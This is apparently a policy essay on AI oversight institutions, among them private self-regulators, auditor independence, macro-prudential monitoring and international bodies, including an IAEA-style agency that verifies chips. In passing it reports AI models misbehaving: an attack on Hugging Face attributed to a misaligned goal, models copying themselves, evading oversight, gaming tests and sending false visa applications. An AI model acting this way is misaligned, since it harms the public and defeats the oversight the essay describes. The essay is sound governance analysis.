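Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the idea is still an option for the Super Intelligence Force, which includes Bessent. In October, Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may permit the industry to set up such an organisation. None of the deadlines that officials announced on 3 December concerned one of these bodies.

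This appeals to the administration because the White House asked Congress in March not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and a private organisation might satisfy that request. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that industry bodies may become one of the main ways to govern AI in the United States because the Supreme Court has made it easier for companies to challenge federal agencies.

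But the courts also limit what a private body can do. A Cato Institute commentary describes how the government gradually took control of securities self-regulation. The original 1934 law left stock exchanges a great deal of freedom. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government "would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve and change the exchanges' rules.

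In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion can put a stockbroker out of business, and a refusal to certify a model could do similar damage to an AI company. If a private AI body refused a certificate on day 28 of a 30-day review, and federal officials then had to examine the case from the beginning, the private review would have saved very little time. Congress could limit the delay by setting a deadline for the officials, and could specify whether the model must stay off the market in the meantime.

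Cato proposes splitting the work among several small private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. The cybersecurity agency CISA might supervise one for hacking, and the health department one for biological risks. CAISI would set the thresholds and minimum tests, and the government would still decide whether to block a model. Keeping that power public is sensible, but no existing agency is an obvious choice to supervise work on loss of control, and a developer might have to submit one model to three or four examiners.

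A regulator's independence also depends on how many companies fund it. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If six developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget. A legal duty to pay would stop a company from withdrawing its money after a bad result, but the largest developers would still have considerable influence over an organisation that could not function without them.

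*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen (a former chief AI officer of the NSA), Tabassi and Duffy, compares an industry-funded evaluator with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Its proposal would bar AI companies from funding the writing of safety standards and spend their money on shared testing equipment instead. Separate institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. Companies would have to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally.

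Nguyen and colleagues also point out that FINRA's inspections have never produced a national security secret. A body with early access to every frontier model would attract foreign spies, and its findings might include ways to attack a power grid. It would need staff with security clearances and rules on classified information from the start.

Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of past financial crises, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation, as long as it does not replace public oversight. The record of nuclear power supports this view. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, inspect and rate each plant and report privately to the company's chief executive. A poor rating can raise the company's insurance costs.

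*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, is named for the risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner had not fixed the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board for change, and the company's top executives left. Industry pressure worked much better after a public regulator had closed the plant.

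AI developers also depend on one another to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. But most American utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they lost little by telling one another about their mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of a model's weakness might reveal how its developer trained it. The nuclear institute could also compare a plant with dozens of similar ones, whereas nobody has yet established good practice for training a frontier model.

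The Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among most of the leading AI laboratories, is already the beginnings of a similar organisation. According to Lawfare, it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Covino, a cyber policy adviser who favours a system like the electricity grid's, thinks Congress must create or choose a technically competent agency to supervise any such body. The grid's arrangements evolved over decades, and he does not think anyone is ready to introduce an equivalent for AI.

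### Private regulators that compete for business

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. According to Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to oversee developers. The government would audit these regulators and leave the detailed methods to them.

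For example, the government might require that ordinary users be unable to get a model to plan an attack on a water system. One private regulator might require filters and constant monitoring, while another might require the developer to remove the relevant knowledge from the model. Developers would choose between regulators, so each regulator would have a reason to find effective, inexpensive methods. This could produce better tests than a single agency would, particularly while nobody knows which tests are best.

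Developers might also choose the most lenient regulator. The government is supposed to prevent this by revoking the licences of regulators that fail to achieve the required outcomes. That works reasonably well for common harms, such as fraud, because officials can count them. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless regulator could have a perfect record for years. The government would therefore need its own technical experts to judge each regulator's work directly, for instance by repeating some of its tests.

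Lawmakers have proposed weaker versions of the idea. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence if someone sued it over an injury the model caused. This defence would have given companies a strong incentive to get certified, even by an organisation with low standards. An injured person could then have lost a lawsuit because a private body had approved the model too easily.

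Illinois made audits compulsory without offering a special legal defence, while both US House texts would license private evaluators. In his essay, Amodei would accept either a government tester or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. In most of these schemes the developer selects and pays its own examiner, as it does under the White House accord.

### The auditors of Gujarat

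The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that tested what happened when some of these factories no longer chose their own auditors.

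The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Roughly half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a sample of the measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors received more money for accurate reports.

Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is fairly modest compared with the normal variation between plants, but the state achieved it without tightening its pollution limits.

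The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved much less without the repeated measurements. It would therefore be a mistake to copy only the part developers find easiest to accept.

The basic lesson should apply to AI, because an evaluator who depends on a developer for next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Representative Trahan's November revisions would address this by having the government assign evaluators. A central fund would complete the reform by paying evaluators the same amount whether their reports were favorable or unfavorable.

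Random assignment would be harder with AI because only a few organisations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had many auditors. The choice might be between three firms that had all worked for the developer before and might hope to do so again.

The second difference is that there is no agreed instrument for measuring a model's willingness to deceive, and two honest teams may disagree about it. A technician checking a chimney can put in another instrument and compare the result with a numerical limit. Officials could still check evaluators by giving them a model with a deliberately planted flaw. An evaluator that repeatedly missed such flaws would lose its licence, even if no real model had yet caused a disaster.

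### A supervisor for the whole sector

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors concentrated on the health of individual banks. But many banks had made similar bets, and when the bets failed, the banks got into trouble together. Supervisors have since added "macro-prudential" tools, which deal with risks to the whole financial system. Mehta argues in his July 2026 paper that AI needs something similar, because testing one model at a time can miss a danger that several companies share.

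The summer's break-ins support his argument, since Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI announced its case. An official who received confidential reports from every laboratory might have noticed the pattern sooner and warned the others.

Mehta would start with models that companies use internally. His first layer is a reporting system in which company staff, outside researchers and government testers send warnings to a central coordinator. The warnings cover four subjects:

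- dangerous capabilities, such as hacking
- signs that a model is acquiring resources or avoiding oversight
- stolen models and other security failures
- hidden flaws in a model's goals or behaviour

The coordinator would send each report to a specialist group that had agreed in advance how to respond. If a model was trying to copy itself to another network, the group might tell the company to isolate the system and withdraw staff access while it investigated. The most severe cases would go to the National Security Council. Mehta suggests that the US Commerce Department's export control bureau could receive the reports and CAISI could evaluate them, at first voluntarily. Neither has a legal mandate to collect such reports or to force a company to act on them.

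The coordinator would also look for connections between reports. It would raise an alarm if the same method of defeating safeguards worked at two or more laboratories within a set period, or if several laboratories crossed a danger threshold at about the same time. It would track what the companies share, including cloud providers, training data and evaluation tools.

The second layer adjusts each company's safeguards to the danger. International banking rules make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta replaces the capital with safeguards such as stricter isolation, more testing, independent audits and limits on how quickly a company can extend a model's use. He sets their level using three metrics.

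The first, effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the sector. A model with an effective compute of 10^26 operations, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05 in a restricted research environment has a score of 4 × 10^24. If the company connects the model to most of its software and R rises to 0.5, the score rises tenfold and the company must add safeguards, even though the model has not changed. Mehta would set a minimum R for very capable models, so that keeping them in a restricted environment could not reduce their score to nearly zero.

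The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has good access. Mehta suggests a weight of 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for a tester who can only send it prompts, though he describes these figures as placeholders. If the testers were fully independent, 500 hours of testing would count as 500 with full access and 100 with prompts alone. This would give companies a useful incentive to grant outsiders better access, since doing so could reduce their other obligations.

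The third measure is a robustness score from 0 to 1 for how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. It is probably the weakest of the three, because a model that recognised every test and behaved well only during tests could get an excellent score.

Requirements could also tighten for everyone when AI was advancing unusually fast. Mehta proposes a public index based mainly on how quickly the leading laboratories' combined ECAR was rising. If the index rose sharply, the coordinator would have to decide openly whether to demand more safeguards, and it could relax them when progress slowed. The laboratories whose failure could do the most widespread damage would always face the strictest rules, much as the largest international banks do.

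Mehta sees limits to the comparison. Capability is much harder to verify than a bank's balance sheet, which accountants can audit. Investors constantly reassess the risk of lending to a bank, but no market price shows how dangerous a laboratory's models are. Once a misaligned system has spread, there is no rescue equivalent to a central bank lending money in a panic. He also acknowledges that ratios and buffers could give officials false confidence if the numbers behind them were poor.

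AI companies would also try to manipulate the figures, perhaps by understating a model's autonomy or reach. Banks learned to choose assumptions that made their assets look safer, so under the latest international standards, the risk a bank calculates with its own model cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Mehta proposes publishing standard scoring rules alongside each company's own estimates and letting outside auditors check them.

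He also worries that government officials who received every laboratory's secrets could use them for surveillance or to punish a company that had fallen out of political favour. He would restrict what the coordinator could collect and how it could use the information, let companies challenge important decisions in court, and make the system expire unless legislators renewed it. These protections should be in place before the first reports arrive, because a later administration would inherit the whole system.

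The reporting layer looks ready to try. It needs a secure channel, a few specialists, and companies willing to describe their failures, but not an accurate formula for risk. The buffers are much more speculative. Mehta proposes testing them in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a company's internal AI agent, and measuring how quickly officials and companies respond. These exercises would also produce some of the data officials need to decide whether a particular score should restrict a real model.

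## International bodies: what exists and what has been proposed

A country that licensed frontier models could keep a dangerous one off its own market, but it could not stop a company abroad from training the same model or a criminal abroad from using it to attack the country's hospitals. Governments would have to cooperate to prevent that, and so far they have created only forums for discussion. None of the bodies below can demand a model from a developer, inspect a data centre, delay a release or fine anyone.

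| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 independent experts | Assesses the evidence |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN member states | Discusses policy once a year |
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Issue declarations and voluntary commitments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, led by China | Promotes access to AI and common rules |
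| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Exchange views and, in principle, warnings |

The network of national testing institutes that Britain coordinates has no such powers either.

### The UN panel, the Dialogue and the summits

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue by a single resolution in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven fields, from AI science to human rights. It warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In an accompanying statement, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio added that science cannot currently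 guarantee that more capable AI will not cause a catastrophe.

The panel can also work quickly. On 21 September, it published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face, two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, attributes the incident to three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel sees the immediate lesson as the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing.

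A brief like this is most useful to governments that have no testers. Officials in Ghana or Peru can read an assessment that neither OpenAI nor the White House wrote. But the panel cannot compel a company to hand over its logs, and OpenAI does not have to respond to the panel's findings.

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the panel needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he warns that such institutions lose authority when they fail to balance the two. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. That could matter if legislators copied the definition, because a law has to specify which company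 owes a duty. But they can easily add a definition of "developer", as the European and American laws do.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, concludes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules on AI, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty that would.

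The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They have come closer to influencing developers, because companies attend and make promises. At Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for handling dangerous capabilities. Governments there also planned to propose thresholds for intolerable risk before the Paris summit in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

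This lack of follow-through stems partly from each summit host choosing the agenda and supplying the staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, suggests a permanent secretariat that would check between summits whether companies had kept their promises. The secretariat would cost very little and not need a treaty.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

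China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Neither the United States nor any European Union member signed. More countries joined later that month, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman.

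The agreement covers only civilian AI. According to Magliveras, the organisation's functions include helping poorer countries build skills, matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, and aligning national rules and technical standards. It has a council and a secretariat but no inspectors. Magliveras thinks the council might one day adopt principles that bind member governments, but those governments would still have to apply them to their own companies.

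The voting rules could let relatively few countries make the organisation's decisions. The council tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, so with 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of those could carry a decision. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so at first two countries could make decisions. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and China was the first country to ratify it.

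Members will pay annual contributions, and the council may accept money from companies and individuals, provided the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI developer could therefore help fund the body that writes standards for its products. This conflict of interest would become serious if the organisation began to evaluate models.

For now, the organisation looks more like a development agency than a regulator. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Many governments agree and have few alternatives. Kenya belongs to both this organisation and the network of testing institutes, so countries do not necessarily have to choose between a Chinese and a Western group.

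### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese companies produce most frontier models, so an agreement between the two governments would matter more than one among a hundred others. During President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue, but the two announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) otherwise match closely. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

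The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US military, and a quick call from Washington could clear this up. But the US government would first have to know about the break-in. In October, the State Department learned only through a call from Anthropic that an AI model had sent it false visa applications. Neither government's announcement defines an incident or names the officials responsible for reporting one.

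The next exchange was due in November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system is involved in the decision, but that involvement offers little protection. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI, not how companies train or release models.

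That same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China risks little by calling for cooperation while the United States refuses to negotiate. Nobody will know whether China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres until somebody makes a serious offer.

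### Four models for an international institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible tasks of international governance among four bodies, each with precedents in other fields.

| Proposed body | Precedent | Task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Build expert agreement on risks and benefits | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
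| Advanced AI Governance Organization | The UN's aviation and atomic energy agencies | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | Keeping up with the technology and persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Pool researchers and computing power for safety research | Getting access to leading models without draining talent from their developers |

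The UN panel now does much of the commission's job, though on a far smaller scale than the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists worked on a recent IPCC assessment, which drew on 14,000 papers. They doubt that a large, politically representative commission could keep up with AI and suggest that less formal expert panels might do better. The September brief on Hugging Face is a good argument for that approach.

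Only the governance organisation would check whether anyone followed the rules. The least intrusive version would collect countries' reports about themselves, as the Paris Agreement on climate change does. It could go further and examine each country's laws and how well officials enforced them. The most intrusive version would send inspectors into data centres. Ho and colleagues expect that the more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it will be to get countries to agree.

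Robert Trager, an Oxford political scientist who contributed to that paper, developed the middle option with colleagues in 2023. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies or models. Its staff would check whether a country's rules met common standards and whether its regulator enforced them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

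International certification of national regulators has working precedents. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering, and many governments that are not members follow them out of self-interest. Countries can also refuse flights from places that do not meet international aviation standards. With certification, the international body never needs a company's secrets, because it examines the regulator.

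The trade ban is the weak part because it would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can identify where an aircraft was made, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a car's brakes. Banning cloud access to the models themselves would be easier.

The United States might also have failed certification in 2026, since no federal law required its developers to submit to testing. Other countries would then have had to stop buying products made with American AI, and very few would have done so. Certification would put far more pressure on a small country that wanted to use lax rules to attract data centres than on either of the two countries that train most frontier models.

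### How an atomic-energy agency for AI would work

Belfield proposes four institutions that reinforce one another. National regulators would oversee large training runs, and an International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not sell advanced chips to countries that failed the check. The United States and its allies might eventually train frontier models in a joint project.

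The agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. In one example of how the proposed agency would work, a Canadian developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 advanced chips.

The developer notifies Canada's regulator of the training run and submits a risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, the planned tests and the developer's protections against theft. The data centre's owner reports the site. Each chip has a unique number in an international registry, which records every sale from the factory onwards. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Canada shares what the agency needs to know. In the early stages, the agency mostly compares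 such documents with one another and with the findings of independent testers.

Inspectors first need to know that the chips are where the registry lists them. To check, the agency can send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed up the signal, so secretly moving a chip 1,000 kilometres farther away would add at least ten milliseconds to the round trip.

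Inspectors can also visit and examine a random sample of the chips. If 5% were missing or altered, a check of 100 would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time, compared with about 63% if only 1% were. Random checks are therefore good at catching large diversions, which matter most because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips.

The agency would check the data centre through regular reports from its owner, which would show how heavily customers were using the chips but not what they were computing. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for the Nvidia chips of 2023. Together, the 50,000 chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day and finish the declared run in 174 days. If the reports showed 250 days of full use, the data centre would have performed about 4.3 × 10^26 operations, and the agency would ask what the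 extra operations were for. The explanation might be innocent, such as a failed run or work for paying customers. Inspectors would visit only the largest sites, mainly to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

The number of operations used in a training run indicates its size, but not whether the model can hack a power grid. Independent testers would have to examine the model itself, during and after training. Belfield leaves this mainly to national regulators and testing institutes, and the agency would ensure their methods were adequate.

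Canada's regulator could halt an undeclared training run and penalise the developer and the data centre. If Canada ignored the breach, the agency would find the country non-compliant, and the other members would stop selling it advanced chips until it complied. Future chips might also need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, so that members could disable smuggled chips remotely.

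A chip embargo would be faster than the penalty for nuclear violations because it would need only the few countries that make the chips and the machines that produce them, not the UN Security Council. The IAEA can report a nuclear violation to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

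A country would join the agency mainly for access to chips, which it cannot easily stockpile because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. Members would also have some assurance that their rivals were following the same rules, and could share in the agency's research and computing resources. Companies might welcome a single set of requirements in place of a dozen national ones.

The plan builds on national regulation, which has since weakened in the United States. Belfield wrote in September 2024, four months before President Trump revoked the order requiring American developers to report large training runs. An international agency that opened in 2027 would have no US federal regulator whose work it could check, unless Congress had passed one of the pending bills by then.

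### Where chips resemble uranium and where they do not

The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is strongest on the supply side. Belfield reports that each sensitive item on the international list of nuclear-related exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas a single company dominates many of the steps in making an advanced chip. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips matter for frontier training, so controls on those chips need not affect phones or laptops.

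A large data centre is also hard to hide. Belfield expected the biggest training runs of 2030 to need about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. Satellite images can show the buildings, the cooling equipment and the power lines.

Falling training costs undermine the comparison with nuclear oversight. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2026 would cost $1 million in 2030 and $100,000 in 2032. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen in this way, and the IAEA still uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as its measure of roughly how much a country would need.

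An agency could lower its threshold every year to keep covering models with the same abilities, but it would have to monitor many more sites. If it kept the threshold fixed, it would miss increasingly capable models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models from that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, so this problem already exists. Belfield acknowledged that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. They would still give governments some warning of the largest projects, which are likely to produce new capabilities first.

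The comparison with nuclear material breaks down more completely because models can be copied. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by weighing what remains at a site, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on an inexpensive one-terabyte drive. Once a developer or a thief publishes a model, inspecting the original data centre cannot retrieve the copies.

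Controls on chips would limit what someone could do with stolen model weights. A few expensive machines can run one copy of a large model, but running 100,000 copies takes a data centre that inspectors could find. A single copy could still be enough to plan an attack on a water company, so an international agency would need strict rules on protecting weights as well as a count of chips.

AI inspectors would also lack a measure as clear as uranium enrichment. Laboratories everywhere would classify uranium that is 90% uranium-235 as weapons-grade, but testers can disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous. An AI agency could reliably verify how much computing power a country had used long before it could verify that the resulting models were safe.

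### A joint laboratory

Some proposals would have governments build frontier AI together instead of inspecting one another's companies. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that succeeded, gradually absorb the existing frontier projects and later seek agreements with rival countries. One argument for it is that if a single training run eventually costs tens of billions of dollars, only the richest companies and governments will be able to pay for one alone.

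A single project could protect its weights better than six competing companies could protect theirs, and it would have less reason to rush a release. Because several governments would share control, it could also be more legitimate than a project that answered to a founder or a single president.

A joint laboratory owned by governments would put the most powerful AI in very few hands. When several companies compete, customers can leave one that behaves badly, and researchers can compare their models. The governments would also be responsible for overseeing their own project, and might be reluctant to stop it after spending $50 billion on it. A joint laboratory would therefore still need an outside agency with the power to inspect it and halt training.

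An alliance without China could also make the race worse. Beijing would probably see a secure American-led project to build the world's most capable AI as a military programme, regardless of its charter, and would have good reason to speed up its own.

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would be much easier to start because it would study how to make models safe without building the most capable ones. Governments could begin with a shared computing cluster and a few hundred researchers. The project would still depend on developers for access to their latest models, so governments might have to require that access as a condition of public contracts.

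### A General Assembly session on AGI

In 2025, a group of experts convened by former presidents of the UN General Assembly urged the Assembly to hold a special session on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The group wanted governments to consider four measures: a global observatory to track progress and give early warning, an international certification system, a UN framework convention on AGI, and a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency.

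The Assembly cannot order a developer or a country to do any of this, because its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. It can start negotiations and create bodies, as it did with the scientific panel. A framework convention usually commits countries to broad aims and leaves the stricter obligations to later agreements. Countries adopted the climate convention in 1992, and the first binding limits on emissions took effect in 2005.

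A session would still have some value because every country has one vote in the Assembly, so countries that will never train a frontier model could say what they expect from those that do. The observatory is the most practical of the four ideas because it does not depend on an agreed definition of AGI, which does not exist. It could regularly report what the leading models can do and how quickly they are improving. The scientific panel already does some of this, so giving it more staff and computing power would probably be quicker than founding another body.

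### Refusal, delay and poorer countries

**The most serious objection to all of these plans is that the great powers may refuse.** Trump has rejected global regulation outright, and a more sympathetic president would still worry that a rival would break an agreement in secret or that inspectors would steal secrets. Ho and colleagues expect states to have both fears. Such fears have precedents. The Soviet Union held up arms control for years by objecting to inspections on its territory, and in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets.

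Governments verified the arms agreements of the early 1970s with satellites and other intelligence that each side could gather by itself, and on-site inspections came later. Data centres could be monitored in the same way because they are large and use so much power. Monitoring that reports only how heavily a chip is used would also reveal much less than a visit to a laboratory.

Belfield thinks an international agency would most likely start with American allies and without China. That would be simpler to negotiate, but it would leave out the only country besides the United States with several frontier developers. Export controls already restrict China's access to the best chips, so Beijing would have little to lose by staying out. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, China could at least buy those chips again if it accepted inspections. That offer becomes less attractive as Chinese companies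 such as Huawei improve their own chips, so it would be better to make it soon.

Treaties can take years to negotiate and ratify, while a frontier model is out of date in a year or two. The IAEA opened in 1957, but governments did not agree on its model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. The Council of Europe concluded a convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, and according to Magliveras, no country had ratified it by August 2026.

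Countries can move much faster when an agreement is narrow. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on a hotline and ten to sign a ban on most nuclear tests. They left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. China's new organisation went from proposal to signature in a year because it requires almost nothing of its members.

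The US-China incident channel could become a narrow agreement of this kind. The two governments could promise to warn each other within 24 hours whenever a model from one country broke into computers in the other. Each would need a domestic law requiring its developers to report such incidents, but neither would have to let in inspectors or reveal how a model worked. Ho and colleagues suggest leaving technical standards to small expert bodies that can revise them quickly, so diplomats would not have to renegotiate a treaty whenever the tests changed.

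**Poorer countries may lose out.** A chips agreement would divide the world into countries allowed to train powerful models and countries that are not, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. A country with no dangerous projects could fail certification only because it could not afford a regulator. Belfield expects rich chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to complain too.

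Proposals usually combine inspections with benefits, as the IAEA does. Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would provide advanced AI to countries the market serves badly, perhaps on condition that they adopt safety rules. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that access alone would achieve little in places without reliable electricity, internet connections or trained staff. Sharing the AI could also spread dangerous capabilities unless the Collaborative kept control of the model weights and let countries use its models online.

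That arrangement would leave poorer countries dependent on a foreign computer that somebody else could switch off. They can already download Chinese models for free, and China's organisation offers them training and a vote without inspections. A Western-led agency would have to offer more, such as paying for national regulators, guaranteeing a share of computing time and reserving seats on its governing board for countries without frontier developers.
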